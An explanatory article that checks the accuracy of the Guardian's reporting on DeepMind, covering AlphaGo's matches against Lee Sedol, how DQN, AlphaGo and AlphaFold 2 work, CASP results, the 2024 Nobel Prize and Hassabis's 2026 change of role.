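# The Guardian's coverage of DeepMind's AlphaGo, AlphaFold and Demis Hassabis

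## What is DeepMind, who is Demis Hassabis, and what has the Guardian published about them?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory based in London and owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. It took the name Google DeepMind in 2023 and had about 6,000 employees in 2025. Two of its programs made it famous outside computing. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's three founders, ran the company until August 2026. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, and the Observer, its Sunday sister paper until 2025, have covered both programs and interviewed Hassabis.

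### From start-up to part of Google

Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher from New Zealand, and Mustafa Suleyman, whom he knew through family. He had met Legg at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for computational neuroscience at University College London. Legg still works at DeepMind, as its chief AGI scientist. Suleyman moved to Google in 2019 and now runs Microsoft's AI division.

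*The superhero of artificial intelligence* (Burton-Hill, 2016), the Observer's profile of Hassabis, dates DeepMind's founding to 2011, but 2010 is better supported. The founders registered DeepMind Technologies Limited in September 2010, and *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) also gives 2010.

Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind. Press reports of the price range from $400m to $650m. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* gives an estimate of $650m, and the London Evening Standard reported £400m in the week of the sale, which was then about $660m. The upper end of the range is therefore more likely, and some of the lower figures may come from writers who changed pounds to dollars without converting the amount.

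The founders attached conditions to the sale. *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* ("Nobel laureate Hassabis is leaving too", 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists them as an independent ethics board, a ban on military and surveillance uses, and considerable freedom in running the laboratory. It says the ethics board met only once. Google and DeepMind declined to name the board's members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking more autonomy from their owner, but the talks ended in 2021 without a deal. 新智元 adds that DeepMind staff wrote to management in 2024 asking it to end military access to their technology, and had received no substantive answer three months later.

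In April 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research team. In *Google DeepMind*, a message to staff that Google published, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, presented the merger as a way to speed up progress and build more capable systems more safely. DeepMind had wanted distance from Google's products, but it now builds Gemini, the family of models behind them.

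### What DeepMind set out to build

DeepMind's stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else". The technical name for this goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches human ability across all cognitive tasks. A chess computer is not an AGI, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. The Observer's introduction to the 2016 profile described an even more ambitious project, to build software "more powerful than the human brain".

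The company's early work on Atari video games shows how it hoped to reach its goal. Volodymyr Mnih, Koray Kavukcuoglu, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind first described their Atari-playing system, called a deep Q-network or DQN, in 2013. The journal Nature published the full version in February 2015 as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. DQN combines two techniques that also underlie AlphaGo.

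One is the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighting some more heavily than others, and passes on a result. A training procedure sets these weights automatically by running the network on examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired answer, and slightly adjusting every weight to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network usually gives good answers for new cases.

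The other is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The program's only feedback is the score, and points may come long after the joystick move that earned them.

DQN deals with that delay by estimating future points. The network takes in the last four screens of the game, shrunk and turned grey, and puts out one number for each possible joystick action. That number, written Q(s, a), is an estimate of all the points that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later points counting for slightly less. After each move the training procedure compares the estimate with a better-informed one:

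target = r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation)

Here *r* is the reward just received and γ (gamma) is the discount applied to future rewards, which the researchers set at 0.99. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Suppose the network estimates the value of moving left at 2. The paddle moves left, the ball breaks a brick for one point, and the best action on the new screen has an estimated value of 3. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 3, or 3.97. The estimate of 2 was too low, so the procedure adjusts the weightings to bring it closer to 3.97. Over millions of such corrections, the estimates also rise for the earlier moves that set up a broken brick.

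Two other techniques kept the learning stable. The system stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive screens are so alike that learning from them in order skews the network. It also computed the targets from an older copy of the network, updated at intervals, so that they did not shift with every correction. The system chose its moves at random at first, and it kept making some random moves throughout training in case they worked better.

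The researchers tried the same design on 49 games, using the same settings and without giving it the rules. It reached more than three-quarters of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them, and far outscored the tester on some, including Breakout. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points, because random moves almost never reached the first reward and so gave it nothing to learn from.

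"General" here means only that one learning method worked on many games. The researchers trained a new network for each game, on about 38 days' worth of play, and a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. The result still supported DeepMind's bet that a single method could replace much hand-written expertise. The 2013 version reportedly helped persuade Google to buy the company.

### Demis Hassabis

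Hassabis, who grew up in north London, learned chess at four and reached master standard at 13. He bought his first computer with chess winnings and taught himself to program. At 17 he was co-designer and lead programmer of *Theme Park*, a video game that sold several million copies, before taking a degree in computer science at Cambridge. He returned to games in 1997 and the next year founded Elixir Studios, which closed in 2005. He completed a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London in 2009. His research there showed that people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also struggle to imagine new experiences. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and, in 2021, founded Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that applies AI to drug discovery. In 2024 he was knighted and shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold.

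On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. In notes to staff that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu, one of the researchers behind the Atari system and until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily management as senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and oversees the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis said he made the move because he felt AGI was "close at hand", and that he wanted time for "the big picture".

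Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June launch target. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day of the announcement to start his own company. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%.

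It is harder to establish whether Hassabis chose the change or was forced into it. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that the change had been at least a year in the making and that nobody forced him out. They said he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and had been gradually handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu. People close to Hassabis would probably give his side, but Pichai's note also describes long-running discussions about a new role. 新智元 repeats a claim from the news site Pathfounders that Hassabis meant to leave Google altogether, that managers worried about the share price persuaded him to stay, and that he will leave within a year. That claim relies on unnamed industry sources, reported second-hand, and is the weakest of these accounts.

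The Guardian also covered the reshuffle. According to 新智元, it quoted a former Google executive who thought DeepMind's era as an independent entity was over and that it had become an ordinary business unit. The executive's exact words may differ, since 新智元 reported them in Chinese. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), unnamed DeepMind engineers also described a loss of independence, with power moving from London to Mountain View, Google's base in California. Their account fits the change in reporting lines, which leaves DeepMind without its own chief executive for the first time.

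### Two newspapers, one website

Guardian Media Group, which publishes the Guardian, bought the Observer in 1993. The Scott Trust, a company that exists to protect the Guardian's finances and editorial independence, owns the group. In 2016 the two papers were separate titles with the same owner and a shared website, so readers often credit Burton-Hill's Observer profile to the Guardian. The Scott Trust agreed in December 2024 to sell the Observer to Tortoise Media, a British news company, which took ownership on 22 April 2025. Articles published on the Guardian's site since that date are all Guardian articles.

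Samuel Gibbs, a technology reporter at the Guardian, covered Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 and published a list of 15 facts about Hassabis a day later. The paper's AlphaGo coverage began in January 2016, when DeepMind revealed that the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. Steven Borowiec reported the end of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016.

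Science writers covered most of the research stories after that. Ian Sample, the Guardian's science editor, reported on AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned Go without studying human games, and then on the first two AlphaFold results. Linda Geddes reported the release of some 200 million predicted protein structures. The technology desk more often covered the company's conduct and Hassabis's warnings, with Alex Hern writing about DeepMind's ethics unit and Dan Milmo about the risks of AI. Randeep Ramesh attacked DeepMind's use of National Health Service (NHS) patient records in a comment piece. Feature writers wrote the long profiles of Hassabis, first Burton-Hill and then, nine years later, Steve Rose. Savage (2025), the paper's media editor, reported in one of the lighter stories, *DeepMind chief hopes AI can take daily grind out of email*, that Hassabis's team was working on a system to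 sort messages and answer the dullest of them.

| Date | Author | Type of writer | Headline | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Burton-Hill (Observer) | Features | The superhero of artificial intelligence: can this genius keep it in check? | Profile of Hassabis before the Lee Sedol match |
| 15 March 2016 | Steven Borowiec | News | AlphaGo seals 4-1 victory over Go grandmaster Lee Sedol | Final game of the match |
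| 4 May 2016 | Randeep Ramesh | Comment | Google's DeepMind shouldn't suck up our NHS records in secret | DeepMind's access to hospital data |
| 4 October 2017 | Alex Hern | Technology | DeepMind announces ethics group to focus on problems of AI | Launch of DeepMind Ethics and Society |
| 18 October 2017 | Ian Sample | Science | "It's able to create knowledge itself": Google unveils AI that learns on its own | AlphaGo Zero |
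| 2 December 2018 | Ian Sample | Science | Google's DeepMind predicts 3D shapes of proteins | First AlphaFold result |
| 30 November 2020 | Ian Sample | Science | DeepMind AI cracks 50-year-old problem of protein folding | Second AlphaFold result |
| 28 July 2022 | Linda Geddes | Science | DeepMind uncovers structure of 200m proteins in scientific leap forward | Expansion of the AlphaFold database |
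| 24 October 2023 | Dan Milmo | Technology | AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis, says Google DeepMind chief | Interview before the UK's AI safety summit |
| 4 June 2025 | Savage | Media | DeepMind chief hopes AI can take daily grind out of email | Hassabis on "next-generation email" |
| 4 August 2025 | Steve Rose | Features | Demis Hassabis on our AI future: "It'll be 10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution – and maybe 10 times faster" | Long interview with Hassabis |

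## How did the Guardian report AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, and how accurate was it?

The Guardian got the results of AlphaGo's matches right, and its brief explanations of the program were mostly sound. It overstated Lee Sedol's ranking and badly understated the size of the game. More seriously, its report on the first game didn't mention that AlphaGo had learned from games played by humans.

Alex Hern reported Fan Hui's defeat for the Guardian in January 2016. John Naughton then called the result "an extraordinary breakthrough" in an Observer column, *So where do we ‘Go’ from here?* He also raised the obvious question of why a game played with plain black and white pieces should be any harder than chess, when a computer had already beaten the world chess champion in 1997.

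### How AlphaGo works

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the Nature paper on AlphaGo, puts the number of legal moves per turn at about 250 in Go and 35 in chess, and the length of a game at about 150 moves in Go and 80 in chess. A program can't check every possible sequence of moves in Go, because there are roughly 250^150, or about 10^360. Chess programs search some way ahead and then score the resulting position, but researchers had no reliable way to score a Go position.

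AlphaGo reduces the search with two neural networks, which DeepMind trained in three stages. A policy network identifies promising moves, so the program does not have to try them all. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program does not have to follow every line to the end.

The researchers first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group. The researchers also trained a cruder move predictor, which was right only 24.2% of the time but ran about 1,500 times faster.

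DeepMind then trained a copy of the policy network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

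The value network was harder to train. The researchers first used complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each taken from a different game of self-play, and the errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

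During a match, a method called Monte Carlo tree search combines these parts. It runs many simulations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

*Q* is the average result of the simulations through that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose move A has a *P* of 0.40 and move B has 0.06, both have a *Q* of 0, and *u* is exactly P / (1 + N). The search starts with A. After six tries, A's bonus has dropped from 0.40 to 0.057, which is below B's 0.06, so the search tries B. If B then leads to good positions, its *Q* rises and the search runs more simulations through it.

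AlphaGo scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of having the fast move-picker play the game out to the end. It uses this average to update *Q* for every move on the path to that position. When the search stops, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

This search uses the policy network trained to imitate people. The self-trained network was the stronger player but worked less well in the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a more varied range of good moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

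On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips beat the single-machine version 77% of the time. This larger version played Fan in October 2015, winning the first game by 2.5 points and the other four by resignation. Fan was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that runs to 9.

### The five games

Lee was a much stronger opponent. He had won 18 international titles, the second most in the world, according to the Daily Maverick's *Human Go champ scores surprise victory over supercomputer*. The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, with $1m for the winner. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board.

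AlphaGo won a close first game. In the second it played move 37, a "shoulder hit", which is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone on the side nearer the centre. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) identifies this move as the apparent turning point. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, according to the Prindle Institute, an ethics institute. The search had therefore led AlphaGo to a different move from those favoured by its policy network, which suggests moves. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, said in IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* that the search can reach a conclusion that "overwhelms" the network's suggestion. Professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, while AlphaGo's estimate of its chances rose through the second half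 of the game.

The Guardian's *Google's AlphaGo wins second game against Go champion* (2016) reported the score but did not mention move 37, which made the game famous. Its seven sentences mostly repeated the background to the match. It said Google's team had compared the first win to a moon landing, which matches a tweet by Hassabis that the American Go E-Journal (2016) quoted: "We landed it on the moon".

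Lee attacked in game three and started a large *ko* fight, in which the players can take turns recapturing the same point. AlphaGo won the fight and, with it, the match. Fortune's account of the game, *Google's Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human* (Morris, 2016), drew on the Guardian's reporting.

AlphaGo was ahead for the first half of game four, until Lee played move 78 in the middle of the board. Silver said that the program had given this move, too, a chance of 1 in 10,000. In the search formula, a very low *P* gives a move a very small bonus, so AlphaGo had probably spent few simulations on what might follow, which may be why the move did so much damage. AlphaGo had to replan, and its simple rule for managing time did not make it search for longer. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, dates the program's mistake to its next move. AlphaGo later played several strange moves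 that lost points, and resigned after move 180.

In the final game, AlphaGo recovered from an early error and Lee resigned after 280 moves, about 2.5 points behind. Lee said afterwards that he did not feel AlphaGo was necessarily better than him.

### Two versions of one article

The News Sniffer website, which records changes to news articles, has two versions of the Guardian's *Google's AlphaGo AI defeats human in first game of Go contest* (2016). The Guardian replaced the first version with a much fuller report about two hours later. The first version was probably at least partly agency copy, because its opening sentence is identical to an Associated Press photo caption printed with Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (2016).

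| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The result | Lee bowing and making his first move |
| People quoted or paraphrased | Lee, Hassabis, and the Korean Go master Yoo Chang-hyuk | Lee, Hassabis, the commentator Chris Garlock, the American student player Ben Lockhart, and Andrew Okun, president of the American Go Association |
| Lee's status | "South Korean Go champion" | "The world champion" |
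| Size of the game | "Near-infinite" board positions | "Trillions of possible moves", as well as "near-infinite" positions |
| Intuition | AlphaGo's makers say computers can mimic it | Players need it to master Go |

The second version described more of the scene and gave a basic account of the game, but it left out Yoo, the only professional player in the first version other than Lee. The rewrite also introduced some small errors, such as calling the stones "tiles" and treating Sedol as Lee's surname. Neither version quoted an AI researcher from outside DeepMind.

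Both versions explained the technology in almost the same words. The machine played against itself, adjusted its neural networks by trial and error, narrowed down the possible moves and predicted the winner. All of that is correct, but both versions left out that the network that suggested moves had learned from human games, so a reader would conclude that AlphaGo had taught itself from nothing. The omission also made it harder to see what was new about the version DeepMind built in 2017, which used no human games.

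The account of the play was mostly accurate. The second version gives the game's length as three and a half hours, which fits DeepMind's record that each side had two hours, AlphaGo used nearly all of its time and Lee had almost 30 minutes left. Its description of Lee's early aggression as "putting AlphaGo on the defensive" is less convincing. Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo did not back down from the fights, and the British Go Association credits AlphaGo with starting one early on.

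### Checking the Guardian's claims

The Guardian's phrase "trillions of possible moves" is wrong on any reading. A player never has more than 361 points to choose from. If the Guardian meant sequences of moves, there are already about six trillion ways to play the first five. If it meant positions, there are roughly 2 × 10^170 legal ones. Hassabis's comparison in the same article, that Go has more positions than the universe has atoms, was much better, since the observable universe is usually estimated to have about 10^80 atoms. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) also misdescribed the scale, calling the number of moves "incomputable" although it is finite.

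Lee was a great champion but not *the* world champion. Go has several international titles, and he had won many of them. Janjevic (2016), in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*, reported that the Go Ratings website placed AlphaGo fourth in the world, one position above Lee, so three people ranked higher than he did. The Guardian's game two report nevertheless called him "the best human player". DeepMind had more carefully described him as the top player "of the past decade". The difference mattered because a win over Lee did not yet show that AlphaGo could beat everyone.

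The Guardian also told readers that experts had expected such a win to take another decade. The forecast was real, but the evidence for it is thinner than the wording suggests. Silver and colleagues make the same claim about beating a professional, citing works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A ten-year forecast made in 2000 or 2002 would have expired well before the match, so only the 2014 work could support the claim that AlphaGo arrived a decade early. None of the three is a survey of researchers, so "some experts" would have been safer than the first version's "AI experts".

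The claim that AlphaGo could "mimic intuition" is fair if intuition means recognising a good move without working through the consequences. The policy network did that well enough to beat Pachi with no search, and AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov. An article in Quanta Magazine likewise argues that DeepMind had found a way to bottle "something very like that intuitive sense". Against Lee, though, AlphaGo also checked the network's suggestions with an enormous amount of calculation, and it played move 37 because that calculation outweighed the network's assessment. The first version rightly attributed the claim to AlphaGo's makers, who had an interest in it.

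The Guardian also described the win as a breakthrough, but specialists disagreed about whether it was one. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* argues that the algorithms contained no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs". Tree search, neural networks and reinforcement learning all existed before AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues claim that their way of combining these methods was new, and no earlier program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap. It is therefore reasonable to call the result a breakthrough, though it is less clear that the methods were.

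### Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero and the word "mastered"

AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the 19-year-old world number one, by three games to none in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. DeepMind then retired it from matches against people.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, followed that October. Sample's (2017) *'It's able to create knowledge itself'* explained clearly that earlier versions had trained on human games and that this one had started from random moves. DeepMind (2017) describes a loop in which an untrained network plays Go against itself with the help of a search, then learns to predict the moves and winners of those games. The improved network makes the search stronger in the next round. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, so Sample's figure of "millions" was right.

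Sample made one mistake about the versions. He wrote that AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against "the 2015 version", which he said had beaten Lee the following year. DeepMind had improved the program between its matches against Fan and Lee, and the Guardian's own first report from Seoul had noted that progress. In other respects this was the paper's best report on AlphaGo. Sample quoted two academics from outside DeepMind and warned that the method only worked on problems that a computer could simulate perfectly.

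He also wrote that AlphaGo Zero had "mastered" Go, a word the Guardian had already used of AlphaGo after its first win over Lee, four days before Lee beat it. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Sample that people would probably never catch up with computers at the game. That still holds in ordinary play, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reported a serious weakness in KataGo, a strong open-source program that also learned through self-play. An opponent trained to exploit KataGo won more than 97% of games against a version playing at superhuman strength.

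The opponent won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, not by playing good Go. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat strong programs without a computer's help. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so Wang and colleagues could not try the attack on it, but the attack also worked against other programs built on similar methods.

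## How did the Guardian report AlphaFold and the 2024 Nobel Prize, and how accurate was it?

The Guardian reported AlphaFold's results correctly, and its first article about the program, in 2018, was suitably cautious. Its later wording was too strong. In 2022 it said that AI had "deciphered" structures that AlphaFold had only predicted, some much more confidently than others. The newspaper also repeatedly raised the prospect of new medicines, but by mid-November 2026 Hassabis's drug company had not tested any on people.

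### The protein structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 types. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids from DNA, but measuring the shape can take years. In the traditional method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein and record how it scatters X-rays. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), researchers had catalogued about 180 million sequences by 2020 but measured only about 170,000 structures.

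In principle, the sequence is enough to work out the shape. The American scientist Christian Anfinsen found that a protein he had unfolded always returned to the same shape, and concluded in 1961 that the sequence alone determines the shape. But a computer can't try every possible shape. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A computer checking a trillion of them per second would need about a billion billion times the age of the universe. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this difficulty in 1969. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024) gives a minimum of 10^47 shapes for a chain of that length. The Guardian's figure, 1 followed by 300 zeros, matches Levinthal's estimate for a typical protein.

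### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, the version DeepMind entered in the 2020 contest, gets around this by looking for evidence of which parts of the chain touch. It first searches databases for related sequences, often from other species, and lines them up. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids of a human protein carry opposite electric charges, which attract each other. In the fish version of the protein, both charges are reversed, and in the yeast version, both amino acids repel water instead. A change in only one would probably have weakened the bond between them, so the matching changes suggest that the two touch in the folded protein, even though 67 others separate them along the chain.

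A transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input matter most to one another, then works on the lined-up sequences and a map of how close each pair of amino acids is likely to be. It uses each to improve the other. Geometry also limits the possible distances. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom.) The last part of the network turns this information into a three-dimensional shape, and the program runs the result through the network again to refine it. The Academy describes three such cycles.

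DeepMind trained all parts of the system together on about 170,000 known protein structures and large databases of sequences whose structures nobody had measured. Training took a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics chips.

AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. It learned to do this in training by estimating how closely its predictions would match measured structures. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, while those below 50 often mark parts of the chain that have no fixed shape. One protein can have a core that scores 95 and a loose tail that scores 40, so a single score for the whole protein can mislead.

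### The 2018 and 2020 contests

The test of such programs is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, which John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994. Every two years, the organisers send teams the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters are still measuring or have just measured but not published. The main score, the Global Distance Test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. Moult considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiments.

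The best teams had scored about 40 at most before 2018, when the first AlphaFold scored almost 60. In a Guardian report that a biology blog reposted as *AI program's understanding of proteins could usher in new era of medical progress* (2018), Ian Sample wrote that AlphaFold had made the most accurate prediction for 25 of 43 proteins, compared with three for the runner-up. That tally makes the lead look larger than it was, because a team can come first by a tiny margin. In its later Nature paper on the program, DeepMind instead counted highly accurate predictions and found 24 for AlphaFold and 14 for the next best method.

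Sample's article was otherwise good. It correctly described that version's two stages, in which a network predicted distances and angles and a second step adjusted a draft structure to fit them. It also quoted a competitor, Liam McGuffin of Reading University, who noted that DeepMind had more resources than his group. Most importantly, it included Hassabis's assessment: "We've not solved the protein folding problem, this is just a first step". Sample's remark that AlphaFold's win was perhaps "predictable" is harder to defend, since the Academy says it surprised many people.

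Two years later, *DeepMind AI cracks 50-year-old problem of protein folding* (Sample, 2020) reported a much better result. The Taipei Times reprint (2020) gives AlphaFold a median score of 92.5, and 87 for the hardest proteins. DeepMind's figures were 92.4 and 87.0, with an average error of about 1.6 ångströms. The article said this accuracy was comparable to that of laboratory methods, which was fair for most of the proteins but not all. About two-thirds of the predictions scored above 90, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020).

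Sample also quoted Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and president of the Royal Society, who called the work "a stunning advance". Ramakrishnan was from outside DeepMind, but the same tribute appears in the company's own announcement, so the quote was not exclusive to the Guardian.

### Had DeepMind "cracked" protein folding?

Sample had good grounds for the word "cracked", because CASP's organisers recognised AlphaFold as a solution. *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge* (Kahn, 2021) explains that they meant the problem as Anfinsen had framed it, which was to predict a protein's structure from its sequence. But DeepMind acknowledged that it still had to learn how proteins join into groups and how they interact with DNA and small molecules. Smithsonian Magazine also reported that the program handled repetitive sequences poorly.

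Prospect's *DeepMind has predicted the shape of every protein known to science* (2022) raises the deeper objection that AlphaFold "sidesteps" the folding problem. AlphaFold uses patterns in known proteins to predict a chain's final shape, without calculating the many shapes the chain passes through in a cell to get there. Prospect compares this to predicting a football result from the teams' past matches.

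The objection is correct about what AlphaFold explains, and it matters for some medical questions. In his 2018 article, Sample expressed hope that predicting a protein's shape would help scientists work out how it might misfold and cause disease, but the structure of a correctly folded protein can't by itself show how folding goes wrong.

But the football comparison makes AlphaFold sound cruder than it is. AlphaFold still had a median score of 87 in CASP's hardest category, which consists of proteins with no similar known structure to copy. It may do worse on shapes unlike anything in its training data, as Prospect also warns.

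Most users care mainly about a protein's final shape. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped assess the 2020 contest, said AlphaFold had let his team solve a structure they had been stuck on for almost a decade. Stephen Curry, a crystallographer at Imperial College London, told Prospect that researchers would still need to check the predictions, but could use them as a starting point for interpreting difficult X-ray data. By October 2024, more than two million people had used AlphaFold 2. It would therefore be accurate to say that DeepMind had largely solved the prediction of single protein structures, though how proteins fold remained a separate question.

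### The 200 million structures

In July 2022 DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) expanded their free database of AlphaFold structures from under a million to more than 200 million. Linda Geddes reported in the Guardian that AI had "deciphered the structure of virtually every protein" known to science, under a headline that said DeepMind "uncovers" the structures. Both verbs suggest that the structures had been established. EMBL's *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science* more carefully called them predictions.

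The number of proteins was right but their quality was uneven. Prospect reports DeepMind's breakdown of the 214 million predictions, from which the approximate totals follow:

| DeepMind's rating | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate | 35% | 75 million |
| Good enough for many kinds of research | 45% | 96 million |
| Neither | 20% | 43 million |

These ratings rest on AlphaFold's own confidence scores. The great majority of these proteins had no experimental structure to compare the predictions with. Biologists can use the scores to decide which predictions to rely on, but the scores are not a laboratory check.

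Some proteins have no single structure to decipher. Prospect cites estimates that 37–50% of human proteins contain disordered regions, which stay loose and can change shape. This flexibility often helps a protein bind to several partners. A low confidence score from AlphaFold may be correct for such a region, and researchers can use it to find where the disorder is.

The release also changed less than "scientific leap forward", another phrase in the Guardian's headline, implies. Nature (2022) reported that DeepMind's software had been available for a year, so researchers could already predict a protein's structure themselves. The expanded database saved them the work. Eduard Porta Pardo, a computational biologist in Barcelona, told Nature that it would add significant knowledge because it covered a much wider range of organisms than existing collections, which leaned towards humans, mice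 and other mammals. Geddes's sentence would be more accurate if it said that AI had predicted structures for nearly all known proteins, about four-fifths of them well enough to be useful.

### The Nobel Prize and its headlines

The Academy awarded half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing proteins by computer. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development, shared the other half for predicting protein structures. Baker therefore received 5.5m of the 11m kronor (£810,000), and Hassabis and Jumper received 2.75m each.

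Baker works in the opposite direction, from structure to sequence. His program, Rosetta, originally predicted structures from sequences, and did well at CASP in 1998. His group then reversed it so that they could draw a new shape and have Rosetta propose a sequence that would fold into it. They tested a design by putting a gene for the sequence into bacteria, which made the protein, and then measuring the protein's structure with X-rays. In 2003 they published Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape unknown in nature. Its measured structure matched their design almost exactly.

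On the day of the announcement, the Guardian's headline was "Google DeepMind scientists win Nobel chemistry prize", which RNA News' *Google DeepMind scientists win Nobel chemistry prize* (2024) preserves. The headline omitted Baker, who won the largest share of the prize, but the line below it named him, and the first sentence mentioned "an American biochemist".

The next day's print edition carried a fairer headline on the report by Devlin (2024), *Google DeepMind duo and biochemist win chemistry Nobel for work on proteins*. But its first sentence was less accurate than the online version's, which said the three had won for "predicting and designing" protein structures. The print version mentioned only prediction, leaving out the design work that had earned Baker half of the prize. Devlin corrected this two paragraphs later by clearly describing Baker's new proteins and their uses in vaccines,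 nanomaterials and sensors.

The "duo" no longer work together at DeepMind. Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company, after nearly nine years. *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the move. Jumper had joined DeepMind soon after finishing a doctorate in 2017. The Academy credits him with decisive ideas after work on the first AlphaFold reached a dead end. He said Hassabis "took a real chance" by putting him in charge of the team.

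### Has AlphaFold led to new medicines?

The Guardian linked AlphaFold to medicine from the start. Sample's 2018 report referred to a new era of medical progress and his 2020 report to "designer medicines", and Samuel Hume discussed AlphaFold's medical promise in a 2025 opinion piece. The link is reasonable because most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and a chemist who knows the protein's shape can narrow down which molecules to test.

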